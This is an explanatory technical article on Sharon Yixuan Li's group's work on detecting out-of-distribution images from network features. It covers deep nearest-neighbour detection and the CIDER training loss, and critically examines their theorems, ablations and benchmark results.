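# Sharon Yixuan Li on detecting unfamiliar inputs from learned features: deep nearest neighbours and CIDER

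## Why look at a network's features instead of its output scores?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs unlike a machine-learning model's training data, so that the model can decline to answer them. An ordinary image classifier needs this because it picks from a fixed list of classes and has no option for "none of these". An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and OOD otherwise. In most experiments, the OOD inputs belong to none of the classes on the list.

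Sharon Yixuan Li, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, has worked on this problem since at least 2017. In *Making AI safe and reliable*, written for a general audience, Li (2021) described an object detector that was trained on self-driving car datasets and made overconfident predictions about a helicopter and a cow. She added that a medical system runs the same risk with a disease missing from its training set, which may lead to mistreatment. In spring 2024, she told L&S Magazine that she wants the model "to abstain from making a prediction" in such cases.

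In two papers, Li's group detected unfamiliar images using the vector a network computes for each image just before it chooses a class. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, by Yiyou Sun, Yifei Ming and colleagues (2022), measures how far that vector lies from the vectors of training images. *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, by Ming, Sun and colleagues (2022), introduces CIDER, a way of training the network so that these distances become more informative. Li is the last author of both. Many earlier detectors relied on the network's final output instead, and Li had helped to build some of the best known.

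### From an image to a verdict

For an input x, the network computes a feature, also called an embedding. This is a vector φ(x), usually from the last layer before classification. It has 512 entries in the network that Sun and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and 2,048 in the one they used for ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. The final layer turns the feature into one number per class, the logit f_c = w_c·φ(x) + b_c, where the network learns the weights w_c and b_c in training. The softmax function then converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

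p_c = exp(f_c) / Σ_j exp(f_j)

The class with the largest p_c is the prediction, and the size of that p_c passes for the network's confidence.

An output score is any measure of familiarity that a detector computes from the logits or the softmax probabilities. The simplest is the maximum softmax probability, which is the network's confidence. For any score S(x), the detector accepts the input as ID if S(x) reaches a threshold λ and otherwise rejects it as OOD. Researchers typically set λ so that the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs and wrongly rejects the other 5%. Setting λ this way requires no examples of OOD data, which is useful because nobody knows in advance what the unfamiliar inputs will look like.

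FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. If a detector accepts 950 of 1,000 ID images and 300 of 1,000 OOD images, its FPR95 is 30%; lower is better. AUROC doesn't depend on a single threshold. It is the probability that a random ID input scores as more familiar than a random OOD input, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation.

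### What training rewards

Most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy. For each training image the loss is −log p_y, where y is the correct class, so it shrinks as the probability of that class approaches one but never reaches zero. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (2022), which Li co-authored, links overconfidence to this loss. The logits form a vector with a length and a direction. Increasing only the length doesn't change the predicted class, but it lowers the loss on every image the network already classifies correctly, so training keeps increasing it. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the leading class a probability of 0.67. Multiplying them by five raises that probability to 0.99 and leaves the classes in the same order.

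Supervised contrastive loss (SupCon), which Khosla and colleagues published in 2020, works on the representation instead of the class probabilities. In each batch, the loss falls when images of the same class have similar vectors and images of different classes have dissimilar ones. The vectors are first normalised, or divided by their length, so the loss compares only their directions. This training does not produce class predictions, so researchers then fit a linear classifier to the features.

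Neither loss has a term for images outside the training classes, and Li uses this omission as her general explanation of the problem. In her abstract for the University of Queensland seminar *How to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data in the Wild?* (Luo, 2023), she faulted standard training for minimising error on ID data alone and ignoring the uncertainty that arises outside it. Her student Du (2025) gave the same diagnosis in his thesis, *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning*, writing that models become overconfident on OOD data because "the decision boundary is not conservative".

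### Confidence far from the training data

Du, Wang and colleagues (2022) illustrate the problem with a two-dimensional example in *VOS*, another paper with Li as last author. They trained a three-way softmax classifier on points sampled from three Gaussian clouds, one for each class, and mapped its uncertainty over the plane. The classifier was overconfident in regions far from all three clouds.

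A one-dimensional example shows how a classifier can be confident about an unfamiliar input. Suppose class A is a bell curve centred at 0 and class B is a bell curve centred at 4, equally common and each with a standard deviation of 1. For an input at 4, the probability of B is 0.9997. For an input at 20, sixteen standard deviations beyond the centre of B, the probability of B is even higher, within 10⁻³¹ of 1. These are the exact probabilities if the input comes from either A or B, so the high confidence isn't due to a training error. Softmax only compares the classes with one another, and an input at 20 is far more likely under B than under A, though extremely unlikely under both.

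Du and colleagues pair their drawing with a photograph of a moose for which a detector trained on road scenes gave a high-confidence prediction, but nothing shows that the moose's feature vector lies far from the training data, as the input at 20 does. Sun and colleagues in fact observed that OOD images tend to have shorter feature vectors than ID images. The drawing therefore shows that high softmax confidence can't be relied on far from the training data, but not how often real images end up there.

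### Repairing the output score

One response is to compute a better score from the outputs, as much of Li's own work does. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017, published at ICLR 2018) introduced ODIN, a detector that divides the logits by a constant, the temperature, before applying softmax. Before scoring each image, ODIN also perturbs it slightly in the direction that raises its softmax score. The perturbation can affect in-distribution (ID) images more strongly than out-of-distribution (OOD) images, which widens the gap between their scores.

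*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) replaced the softmax score with the energy of the logits, E(x) = −log Σ_j exp(f_j), where a lower energy indicates a more familiar input. One example in the paper compares an in-distribution image with a picture from SVHN, a collection of house numbers. Their softmax confidences are almost the same, at 1.0 and 0.99, but their negative energies are 11.19 and 7.11. Softmax hides this difference because the logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals E(x) plus the largest logit. For both images, these two terms almost exactly cancel, which removes the information about how large the logits were.

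The 2022 paper on logit normalisation addresses the same problem during training, by normalising the logit vector so that the network cannot reduce its loss merely by making that vector longer. Du and colleagues instead generated artificial outliers in feature space and trained the network to separate them from real examples by energy, a score computed from the network's outputs. They therefore first used their three-cloud drawing to motivate a better output score, and used features only to achieve it.

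The energy score still fails to flag the input at 20. In the two-class example, the logits for an input x are 0 for A and 4x − 8 for B. The negative energy is therefore about 8 at the centre of B and about 72 at 20, so the remote input counts as more familiar. A CIFAR-10 feature has 512 entries but produces only ten logits, so it can change in at least 502 independent directions without changing any logit. If an unfamiliar image's feature differs from those of the training images only along these directions, no score computed from the logits alone can detect the difference.

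### The Mahalanobis detector

The idea of measuring distance between features predates both of the Wisconsin papers. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, argued that abnormal inputs stand out better in a network's representation space than in its "label-overfitted" output space. Their detector summarises the training features by the mean μ_c of each class and by one covariance matrix Σ, shared across classes, which records how widely features spread around their class means in each direction. The score is

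S(x) = −min_c (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

The expression after the minus sign is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. The factor Σ⁻¹ makes a given displacement count for more in directions where the training features hardly vary. In the two-class example Σ is 1, so the input at 4 scores 0 and the input at 20 scores −256, which is low enough for any sensible threshold to reject it.

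Distance succeeds here where softmax fails on the same bell curves, because part of the distance cancels out of softmax. The expanded squared distance includes the term φᵀΣ⁻¹φ, which grows as a feature φ moves off into empty space. This term is the same for every class, so it cancels when softmax divides by the sum over classes. What remains is linear in φ, which is the form of a classifier's final layer. Lee and colleagues used this equivalence to justify fitting Gaussians to the features of an ordinary softmax network.

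The justification is incomplete because a softmax classifier does not imply Gaussian classes, even though Gaussian classes with a shared covariance imply a softmax classifier. Lee and colleagues wrote only that the features "might" follow such a distribution. The detector therefore assumes that the features of each class form a multivariate Gaussian cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape and orientation. Sharing the covariance also has a practical motive. *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) explains that an estimated covariance matrix is rank-deficient, and so cannot be inverted, when there are fewer samples than dimensions. ImageNet has roughly a thousand images per class, which is too few for a feature with 2,048 entries, but pooling the classes gives about a million images.

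Distance scores did not beat every output score at first. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and images of house numbers as OOD data, Lee and colleagues' plain distance score did better than softmax confidence but worse than ODIN. It overtook ODIN only when they perturbed the inputs or combined features from several layers.

### The case the two papers make

Ming and colleagues argue against output scores because a model's confidence "can be abnormally high on OOD samples", which makes out-of-distribution (OOD) samples hard to tell from in-distribution data. They say distance-based methods avoid this problem by using features. Overconfidence plays a smaller part in the nearest-neighbour paper, where Sun and colleagues mention it in their review of related work. They mainly criticise another feature-based approach, the Mahalanobis detector, for assuming that features follow a Gaussian distribution.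 In the slides for their 2022 conference talk, *Out-of-distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, they describe the features as "NOT Gaussian Distributed".

Neither paper calls for abandoning output scores, and Li did not abandon them. Her papers on logit normalisation and on artificial outliers date from 2022, the same year as the nearest-neighbour detector, so the feature work is best understood as a second line of research alongside her work on scores. In March 2025 she described her goal more generally, as AI systems that are "both powerful and reliable" (Robey, 2025, *Sharon Li receives 2025 Sloan Fellowship*). Her home page, with news up to April 2026, still lists OOD data and uncertainty among her subjects but gives most of the space to the reliability of large language models. She does not compare features with scores in either place.

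The claim that the two papers support depends on an assumption they both state, that OOD inputs land relatively far from ID data in feature space. A network's features may not satisfy it. If a network maps cows into the middle of its cluster for horses, a distance computed there will be as misleading as any softmax probability. Ming and colleagues write that the success of distance-based detection can depend largely on feature quality, and Sun and colleagues call a good embedding and a suitable distance measure both "indispensable". Sun and colleagues focus mainly on finding a distance measure that doesn't rely on the Gaussian assumption, while CIDER is an attempt to improve the embedding.

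## How does nearest-neighbour detection work, and what does it depend on?

The Mahalanobis detector reduces the training data to class means and one covariance matrix. Sun and colleagues keep the training features themselves and measure how far a new image lies from the closest of them. Their detector, KNN, works on a network that someone has already trained:

1. Compute the feature φ(x) of every training image, normalise it to z = φ(x)/‖φ(x)‖, and store the resulting n vectors.
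2. Compute the normalised feature z* of the new image in the same way.
3. Measure the Euclidean distance from z* to each stored vector. The k-th smallest of these distances is r_k.
4. Reject the image as OOD if r_k is above a threshold. Otherwise accept it and let the classifier answer.

These steps don't use class labels, which matter only because they shape the features during training. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes one way to set the threshold, which is to measure the distance from each training feature to its k-th nearest neighbour and take, for example, the 95th percentile of those distances. But the network has already fitted the training images, so new ID images may lie a little farther out and cause more than 5% false alarms. Setting the threshold on held-out ID images avoids this problem.

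Suppose features had only two entries, so that normalised features lie on a circle. Six training features sit at 0°, 5°, 10°, 80°, 85° and 90°, and k is 2. For a test image at 7°, the second-nearest training feature is at 10°, and the distance to it, r_2, is about 0.05. For a test image at 45°, the two nearest are both 35° away, and r_2 is about 0.60. Among the training features themselves, the largest distance to a second-nearest neighbour is about 0.17, so a threshold of 0.2 accepts the image at 7° and rejects the one at 45°. If all six features belonged to one class, their average direction would be 45°, and a detector that measured plain distance from the class mean would rate the image at 45° as the most familiar.

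### Why the features need normalising

When Sun and colleagues tested a network trained with SupCon on ImageNet, the detector worked only if each feature was divided by its length, even though this discards information. This normalisation lowered FPR95 by 61.05 points, to 38.47%. Without it, the detector must have accepted about 99.5% of OOD images, which is worse than the 95% that random scores would accept.

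Unnormalised distance can do worse than random when ID features are longer than OOD features, as they were in this network. For example, an ID feature of length 10 at an angle of 70° from its neighbour, also of length 10, is 11.5 away from it. An OOD feature of length 1 at 90° from the same neighbour is only 10.05 away, so it counts as more familiar although it points in a less similar direction. After normalisation, the distances are 1.15 for the ID feature and 1.41 for the OOD feature, so the ID feature correctly counts as more familiar.

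This explanation depends on OOD features being shorter than in-distribution ones. In *Mahalanobis++*, a retest on 44 ImageNet models, Müller and Hein (2025) report that this does not hold generally. Where it does not, normalisation has less to correct, so not every network should be expected to gain 61 points.

Once the features have length one, the squared distance between two of them is 2 − 2cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. Ranking by distance is therefore the same as ranking by cosine similarity. *OODD* (2025), a later extension of KNN, points out that cosine similarity takes less computation.

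### Choosing k and the stored images

Sun and colleagues considered ten values of k from 1 to 5,000 and settled on 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with a hundred classes) and 1,000 for ImageNet. They chose k without real OOD images by following a validation method from *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), which uses stand-ins such as random noise, the average of two ID images, or an ID image cut into 16 patches that are then shuffled. On ImageNet, the chosen k also performed best on the actual OOD test sets.

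When k is very small, odd training images can mislead the detector. With k = 1, a single training image whose feature lies far from the rest makes any input with a nearby feature look familiar. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) addresses this by pulling extreme training features back towards the centre, where most of the others lie.

A different problem arises when k is larger than the number of training features in a cluster, because the kth neighbour of a familiar image then lies in another cluster. Each cluster in the circle example has three features, so with k = 4 the fourth neighbour of the image at 7° is the training feature at 80°, a distance of 1.19. The image at 45° has an r_4 of 0.68, so the image at 7° is wrongly ranked as the less familiar of the two. ImageNet has about 1,000 images per class, which puts k = 1,000 at roughly this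 limit. It may still work because many ImageNet classes resemble one another, so the next-nearest images come from similar classes.

The method doesn't need to store features from every training image. When Sun and colleagues kept a random 1% of ImageNet's training images and reduced k from 1,000 to 10, FPR95 with the SupCon network rose only from 38.47% to 39.18%. This is because r_k marks the same fraction of the distances in both cases. The closest 1,000 of 1.28 million images make up 0.08% of the set, as do the closest 10 of 12,800. At four bytes per number, the full set of 2,048-entry features takes about 10.5 gigabytes, and the sample takes about 0.1.

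KNN is also reasonably fast. On ImageNet, computing softmax confidence took 7.04 milliseconds per image, while the SupCon version of KNN took 10.47 milliseconds with all the training features and 7.04 with the 1% sample.

Averaging the distances to the k nearest neighbours did about as well as using the k-th distance alone. Features from the layer before classification worked better than the 128-entry vectors from the extra layers that SupCon uses during training, probably because the smaller vectors retain less information. Two other methods that avoid a Gaussian assumption did much worse. On CIFAR-10 features from SupCon, the nearest-neighbour detector had an FPR95 of 11.07%, compared with 40.06% for the local outlier factor, an older method that also starts from distances to neighbours, and 65.49% for isolation forests.

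### The 2022 results against output scores

KNN is the detector applied to a network trained with cross-entropy, and KNN+ is the same detector applied to a network trained with SupCon. On CIFAR-10, KNN averaged an FPR95 of 29.15% over five OOD datasets, compared with 38.02% for energy and 38.43% for ODIN. Its AUROC was also higher, at 94.55% compared with about 93% for the other two. The closest output score was GODIN, a variant of ODIN with its own training loss, which had an FPR95 of 29.82%. KNN's FPR95 was roughly half of energy's on house numbers and on Textures, a collection of surface patterns, but energy did better on Places365, a collection of scenes.

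The ImageNet results are more mixed. Sun and colleagues tested on photographs of species from iNaturalist, on scenes from SUN and Places, and on Textures. All figures are percentages, and the four columns after the training loss give FPR95:

| Detector | Training | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | Cross-entropy | 54.99 | 70.83 | 73.99 | 68.00 | 66.95 | 81.99 |
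| ODIN | Cross-entropy | 47.66 | 60.15 | 67.89 | 50.23 | 56.48 | 85.41 |
| Energy | Cross-entropy | 55.72 | 59.26 | 64.92 | 53.72 | 58.41 | 86.17 |
| KNN | Cross-entropy | 59.77 | 68.88 | 78.15 | 10.90 | 54.68 | 84.37 |
| KNN+ | SupCon | 30.18 | 48.99 | 59.15 | 15.55 | 38.47 | 90.91 |

KNN has a slightly better (lower) average FPR95 than ODIN and energy, but a worse AUROC than either. (Its four rates average 54.43, which differs slightly from the published figure but doesn't change the ranking.) Its FPR95 advantage comes from the Textures dataset. On the other three datasets, its mean FPR95 is 68.9%, compared with 58.6% for ODIN, 60.0% for energy and 66.6% for plain softmax confidence. So for the cross-entropy network, the 2022 results show that distances between features are very good at recognising textures, but not that they beat output scores in general.

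Sun and colleagues give more prominence to KNN+, which beats the best baseline by 18.01 points. That baseline is ODIN on the cross-entropy network, so KNN+ differs from it in both training and score. Replacing ODIN with KNN on the same network accounts for 1.80 of those points, and switching the network to SupCon accounts for the other 16.21. The table doesn't include an output-based score, such as ODIN, on the SupCon network.

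Park, Jung and Teoh (2023) come close to supplying it in *Nearest Neighbor Guidance for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They ran both kinds of score on an ImageNet network whose weights Sun's group had released. Its accuracy of 78.73% is close to the SupCon network's 79.10% and well above the cross-entropy network's 75.08%. Over five OOD datasets, energy had an FPR95 of 40.01% and an AUROC of 90.80%, compared with 42.73% and 90.19% for KNN. Energy also did better than KNN on two of the three other networks they tested. This suggests that much of KNN+'s lead in 2022 came from better features, which would have helped an output score as well.

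### Combining neighbours with other signals

Sun and colleagues tried combining KNN+ with ReAct, an earlier method from Li's group. OOD images can produce extremely high values in some entries of a feature, so ReAct caps every entry before the detector computes its score. Adding ReAct lowered the average FPR95 on ImageNet from 38.47% to 26.45%.

Park and colleagues did not reproduce the 26.45% result. Their combination of ReAct and KNN had an FPR95 of 42.42% on the same four OOD datasets. Neither paper explains the difference, though a different choice of ceiling could be responsible. The 26.45% is best treated as a result from one set-up.

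Park and colleagues' NNGuide combines neighbours with the classifier's confidence. They argue that the two have opposite weaknesses. If a network is trained on cats and dogs, a picture of a fox may land in the narrow gap between the two clusters, close enough to both for KNN to accept it, but the classifier's confidence is low there. Far from both clusters, the classifier's confidence can be high for no good reason, but the distance to the neighbours is large. The ImageNet table partly fits this account, since Textures, the one dataset on which KNN does very well, is the one that Park and colleagues describe as far-OOD.

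NNGuide multiplies the negative energy of the new image by a guidance term:

G(x) = (1/k) Σ s_i · cos(z_i, z)

Here s_i is the negative energy of a stored training image, cos(z_i, z) is its similarity to the new image, and the sum runs over the k images for which this product is largest. Training images that the classifier labels with low confidence therefore count for less. On the network where KNN had an FPR95 of 42.73% and energy 40.01%, NNGuide reached 27.81%. Multiplying the KNN and energy scores gave 33.53%, so weighting each neighbour by confidence works better than just combining the two scores. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, NNGuide barely improved on energy, reaching 64.56% against 66.27%. Park and colleagues attribute this to weak features and a weak classifier, and note that the hybrid needs both to be good.

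### What the theorem proves

Sun and colleagues support their experiments with Theorem 6.1, which they say shows that KNN can reject inputs "equivalent to the Bayes optimal estimator". The Bayes rule is the best decision rule available to someone who knows the true distributions. It accepts an input if its probability of being ID is at least a chosen value β.

The argument starts by turning distance into density. A ball of radius r_k around the new feature z contains k of the n training features, or a fraction k/n. Dividing that fraction by the volume of the ball gives an estimate of how densely ID features are packed there. Normalised features with m entries lie on the surface of a sphere, which has m − 1 dimensions, so the volume grows as r^(m−1) and the estimate is

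p̂_in(z) = k / (c_b · n · r_k^(m−1))

where c_b is a constant. A larger distance always means a lower estimated density, so a threshold on one is equivalent to a threshold on the other.

The theorem then needs a model of the inputs. Sun and colleagues suppose that a fraction ε of them are OOD and the rest ID, which statisticians call a contamination model. The probability that an input is ID is then

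P(ID | z) = (1 − ε)·p_in(z) / [(1 − ε)·p_in(z) + ε·p_out(z)]

The density of OOD features, p_out, is unknown, so Sun and colleagues assume that it equals a constant c_0 wherever the ID density is below some cutoff and zero everywhere else.

Above the cutoff there are no OOD inputs, so the probability that an input is ID is one. Below it p_out is constant, so this probability depends only on the ID density, and it reaches β when that density equals βεc_0/[(1 − β)(1 − ε)]. The theorem sets the cutoff to this value, and in the proof Sun and colleagues write that the cutoff "is chosen to satisfy the theorem". The theorem also sets the distance threshold to match, so the Bayes rule and KNN both accept everything above the cutoff and reject everything below it.

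The equivalence therefore follows largely from the assumption about OOD data and has little to do with nearest neighbours, since it would hold for any other estimate of ID density. In *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) cite earlier work by Bishop for the general point that the Bayes rule reduces to a threshold on ID density if OOD inputs are uniform. They also prove that such a threshold gives the best possible AUROC. The probabilities in Theorem 6.1 are themselves estimates, so the equality would hold even if the estimated densities were badly wrong. The theorem also gives no usable threshold, because the formula for it contains ε and c_0, which are unknown in practice.

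The features of real OOD images do not look uniformly distributed either. A random direction in 2,048 dimensions is almost perpendicular to any given training feature, so uniform OOD features would nearly all lie about 1.4 from their neighbours and would be easy to reject whenever ID features are closer together than that. Yet KNN accepted more than half of the OOD images on ImageNet. Uniformity also depends on the feature space. Järve and colleagues show with a one-dimensional example that stretching an axis can turn the denser of two points into the sparser one. Retraining a network may do the same to its features, and the theorem gives no basis for choosing between networks.

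That leaves the quality of the density estimate. For this Sun and colleagues rely on Zhao and Lai (2020), in *Analysis of KNN Density Estimation*, who proved that the average error is at most a constant times

(k/n)^(1/d) + (1/k)^(1/2)

where d is the number of dimensions, here m − 1. (Sun and colleagues write the bound in little-o notation, which would mean that the error shrinks faster than this expression. Zhao and Lai did not prove that.) Neither paper works out the bound for ImageNet, but the arithmetic is short. With k = 1,000, n ≈ 1.28 million and m = 2,048, the term (k/n)^(1/(m−1)) is about 0.997. It starts at one when k equals n, so more than a million images have barely reduced it. Halving it would take a training set whose size has 620 digits.

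The proof also requires the ID density to stay above some positive minimum, whereas OOD detection concerns regions where that density is close to zero. In the journal version, Zhao and Lai derive a slower rate for densities that can approach zero. They explain that where density is low, the ball must be large to contain k points, so the estimate averages over a region where the density varies a lot.

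The bound could be tighter if features effectively occupied far fewer dimensions than they have entries, and there is evidence that they do. In *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) estimated that describing the last hidden layer of several ImageNet networks takes only about 12 to 25 coordinates, although those layers have 512 to 4,096 entries. If the same bound held with d = 12, the term would be about 0.55, and with d = 25 about 0.75. Both are better than 0.997, but neither guarantees an accurate density estimate. In 12 dimensions, Zhao and Lai's rule for choosing k would also suggest a value of around 7, up to a constant factor, rather than the 1,000 that worked best on ImageNet.

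A detector only needs r_k to be smaller for ID images than for OOD images, so it can work without an accurate density estimate. Ansuini and colleagues found that the features lie on curved surfaces with few dimensions, which suggests a simpler reason why r_k might be smaller for ID images. If an OOD image lands well off such a surface, it is far from every training feature, even if the density along the surface can't be estimated well.

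## How does CIDER shape features for detection?

Much of KNN+'s lead in 2022 probably came from its SupCon features, although SupCon is a loss for classification. A classifier only has to find the class nearest to an image, so modest gaps between classes are enough. Ming and colleagues argue that detection needs wide gaps, because OOD images tend to fall between the classes. Their example, like that of Park and colleagues, is a fox that falls between cats and dogs. CIDER is a training loss meant to keep the features of each class close together and push the classes further apart.

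### A probability model for directions

During training, a small extra network called a projection head turns each feature into a vector with 128 entries, which CIDER normalises to z. Only the direction of z matters, so Ming and colleagues model each class with a von Mises–Fisher (vMF) distribution, the counterpart on a sphere of a round Gaussian cloud. Its density for class c is

p(z | c) = Z(κ) exp(κ μ_c·z)

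The prototype μ_c is a unit vector that stands for the average direction of the class, and μ_c·z is the cosine of the angle between the prototype and an image's feature vector z. κ sets how tightly the feature vectors cluster around the prototype, and at κ = 0 they spread evenly over the sphere. The factor Z(κ) makes the total probability one.

All classes share the same κ, so Z(κ) cancels when the model compares equally common classes. With τ = 1/κ, the probability of class c is

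P(c | z) = exp(μ_c·z/τ) / Σ_j exp(μ_j·z/τ)

This is softmax again, with cosines divided by a temperature τ in place of the usual logits. CIDER uses the vMF model only in training, and by default Ming and colleagues score test images with KNN.

Li's group also used vMF distributions in SIREN, a method for object detectors that shapes the vectors of individual objects rather than those of whole images. Ming and colleagues call SIREN the work closest to theirs, but note that it has no loss that pushes the classes apart.

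### The two losses

The compactness loss is the average, over N training images, of the negative log-probability of the correct class c(i):

L_comp = −(1/N) Σ_i log [exp(z_i·μ_c(i)/τ) / Σ_j exp(z_i·μ_j/τ)]

CIDER's compactness loss falls when an image's features move towards its own class's prototype or away from the others. It is cross-entropy with normalised features and with prototypes in place of the final layer's learned weights.

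The dispersion loss involves only the prototypes of the C classes:

L_dis = (1/C) Σ_i log [(1/(C−1)) Σ_{j≠i} exp(μ_i·μ_j/τ)]

For each prototype, it averages the exponentials of the similarities to all the others and takes the logarithm. The closest pairs dominate that average, so the loss mostly pushes near neighbours apart. CIDER minimises the weighted sum

L = L_dis + λ_c L_comp

Ming and colleagues set λ_c to 2, which makes the two terms similar in size at the start of training, and τ to 0.1.

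Suppose three prototypes lie on a circle at 0°, 60° and 120°. Neighbouring prototypes have a cosine of 0.5, which contributes e⁵ ≈ 148, while the outer two have a cosine of −0.5, which contributes about 0.007. The dispersion loss is about 4.5. If the prototypes move to 0°, 120° and 240°, every cosine is −0.5 and the loss drops to −5. An input midway between two neighbouring prototypes is then 60° from each instead of 30°. A detector that accepts anything within 35° of a prototype would accept this input in the first arrangement and reject it in the second.

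The compactness loss alone would do little to produce the wider arrangement. Even with the prototypes at 0°, 60° and 120°, an image lying exactly on the prototype at 0° has a compactness loss of only about 0.007, so moving the classes further apart would barely reduce it. The example assumes that the unfamiliar input stays midway as the classes spread, which training doesn't guarantee because neither loss uses OOD images.

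### How the dispersion loss reaches the network

Recomputing each class's average over the whole training set would be slow. CIDER instead updates the prototype of class c with each new image of that class:

μ_c ← normalise(α μ_c + (1 − α) z)

This is an exponential moving average. With the default α of 0.95, each image shifts the prototype slightly towards its own direction.

Gradient descent does not adjust the prototypes directly, and the dispersion loss depends only on them, so the loss can work only by changing the encoder, the part of the network that computes the features. In Ming and colleagues' pseudo-code, each batch updates the prototypes before the losses are computed, so the prototypes partly consist of features the encoder has just produced. If the software tracks that dependence, the gradient of the dispersion loss passes through those features to the encoder's weights. If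 it treated the updated prototypes as constants, the dispersion loss would have no gradient and adding it could not change training. Adding it considerably changed the results on one test set, LSUN, which suggests that the gradient does reach the encoder.

The current batch can make up most of a prototype. Each batch contains two altered copies of 512 images, or about 100 copies per class on CIFAR-10. After these 100 or so updates with α = 0.95, only about 0.5% of the old prototype remains. CIFAR-100 has only about ten copies per class in each batch, so about 60% remains and the gradient through the new features is weaker. With α = 0.5, almost none of the old prototype remains, which may be one reason this value worked better on CIFAR-100.

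Ming and colleagues also tried learning the prototypes directly by gradient descent. Over three runs on CIFAR-10, the average FPR95 was 5.08 points lower with the moving average, and the results varied less.

### The measured geometry

Ming and colleagues measured the angles on the CIFAR-10 test set. Dispersion is the average cosine between pairs of prototypes, converted to an angle, and compactness is the same measure between images and their class prototypes. Separability is how much further, on average, OOD images lie from their nearest prototype than ID images do.

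| Training loss | Dispersion (higher is better) | Compactness (lower is better) | Separability (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 67.17° | 24.53° | 12.04° |
| SupCon | 75.50° | 22.08° | 29.86° |
| CIDER | 87.53° | 21.35° | 42.51° |

For ten classes, the largest possible dispersion is about 96.4°, the angle whose cosine is −1/9, and CIDER comes within 9° of it. CIDER widens the gaps between classes by 12.03° compared with SupCon, but tightens the classes by only 0.73°.

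Average dispersion can be high even when some classes remain close together. If four prototypes form two coinciding pairs at opposite ends of the sphere, their average dispersion is the maximum possible for four classes, even though the two classes in each pair are indistinguishable. The dispersion loss penalises this arrangement heavily, but the published average doesn't show whether cats and dogs moved apart as much as cats and trucks.

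Separability also improved unevenly. It rose by 19.82° over SupCon for LSUN, a collection of scenes, but by only 7.51° for CIFAR-100, whose small photographs of objects are much more like the training images.

### Gains over KNN+

With CIFAR-100 as ID data and KNN as the score, replacing SupCon with CIDER lowered the average FPR95 from 60.22% to 46.89%. Energy, the best output score in the comparison, had an FPR95 of 70.72% on a network trained with cross-entropy. Almost half of CIDER's 13.33-point improvement came from LSUN, where FPR95 fell from 48.99% to 16.16%. On Places365, FPR95 barely changed, from 80.74% to 79.63%.

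Three training runs of CIDER on CIFAR-100 averaged 46.45%, with a standard deviation of 2.01 points, so the lead over KNN+ is much larger than the variation between runs. The AUROC lead is less secure, because CIDER averaged 87.60%, with a standard deviation of 1.03 points, against 86.14% for KNN+. The 46.89% may also be slightly optimistic, because it is the best result among the values of α that Ming and colleagues compared on the OOD test sets themselves.

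Ming and colleagues report a gain of 13.33 points in the abstract on the ICLR website, but 19.36 in the abstract of a preprint version of the paper. The larger figure comes from the preprint's main table, which lists CIDER at 40.85%. A second table in the preprint lists CIDER with the KNN score at 46.89%, with no explanation for the difference. The three-run average supports the smaller gain.

CIDER's lead nearly disappears on CIFAR-10, where its FPR95 is 12.95% and that of KNN+ is 13.66%. The 0.71-point difference is smaller than the standard deviation of 1.31 points across three runs of CIDER. The two figures also use different scores, since CIDER's is based on Mahalanobis distance, according to an appendix.

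This weakens the link between geometry and detection, because Ming and colleagues measured geometry on CIFAR-10, where separability rose by 42% over SupCon but detection hardly improved. On Textures, separability rose from 33.45° to 39.60°, yet CIDER's FPR95 was worse than KNN+'s, at 12.33% against 10.11%. One likely reason is that FPR95 depends on the OOD images closest to the ID data. Moving images that the detector already rejects further away raises average separability without helping it catch more OOD images.

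### How much dispersion contributes

Ming and colleagues tested the losses separately and together by training networks on CIFAR-100. The figures for the five OOD datasets and their average are AUROC, in per cent. The last column shows classification accuracy.

| Losses | Places365 | LSUN | iSUN | Textures | SVHN | Average | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compactness | 79.63 | 85.75 | 84.45 | 87.21 | 91.33 | 85.67 | 75.19 |
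| Dispersion | 54.76 | 69.81 | 54.99 | 44.26 | 46.48 | 54.06 | 2.03 |
| Both | 73.43 | 96.33 | 82.98 | 90.42 | 95.16 | 87.67 | 75.35 |

Dispersion alone fails because it doesn't pull images of the same class together. Adding it to compactness raises the average detection score by two points and barely changes classification accuracy, which fits the argument that classification doesn't need wide gaps between classes. Ming and colleagues conclude that dispersion is "key to strong OOD detection".

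The table supports a weaker claim. Adding dispersion helps on LSUN, Textures and SVHN but hurts on Places365 and iSUN, another collection of scenes. Without LSUN, the average is 85.66% for compactness alone and 85.50% for both losses, so the average gain depends entirely on LSUN. Results on Places365 also vary a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 3.90 points, so repeated runs are needed to confirm the drop of 6.20 points there.

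Ming and colleagues found that CIDER outperformed SupCon in other set-ups, including a range of batch sizes and a larger network. CIDER also outperformed SupCon on all four OOD datasets when they fine-tuned the last part of an ImageNet network on 100 ImageNet classes.

### Spreading the prototypes before training

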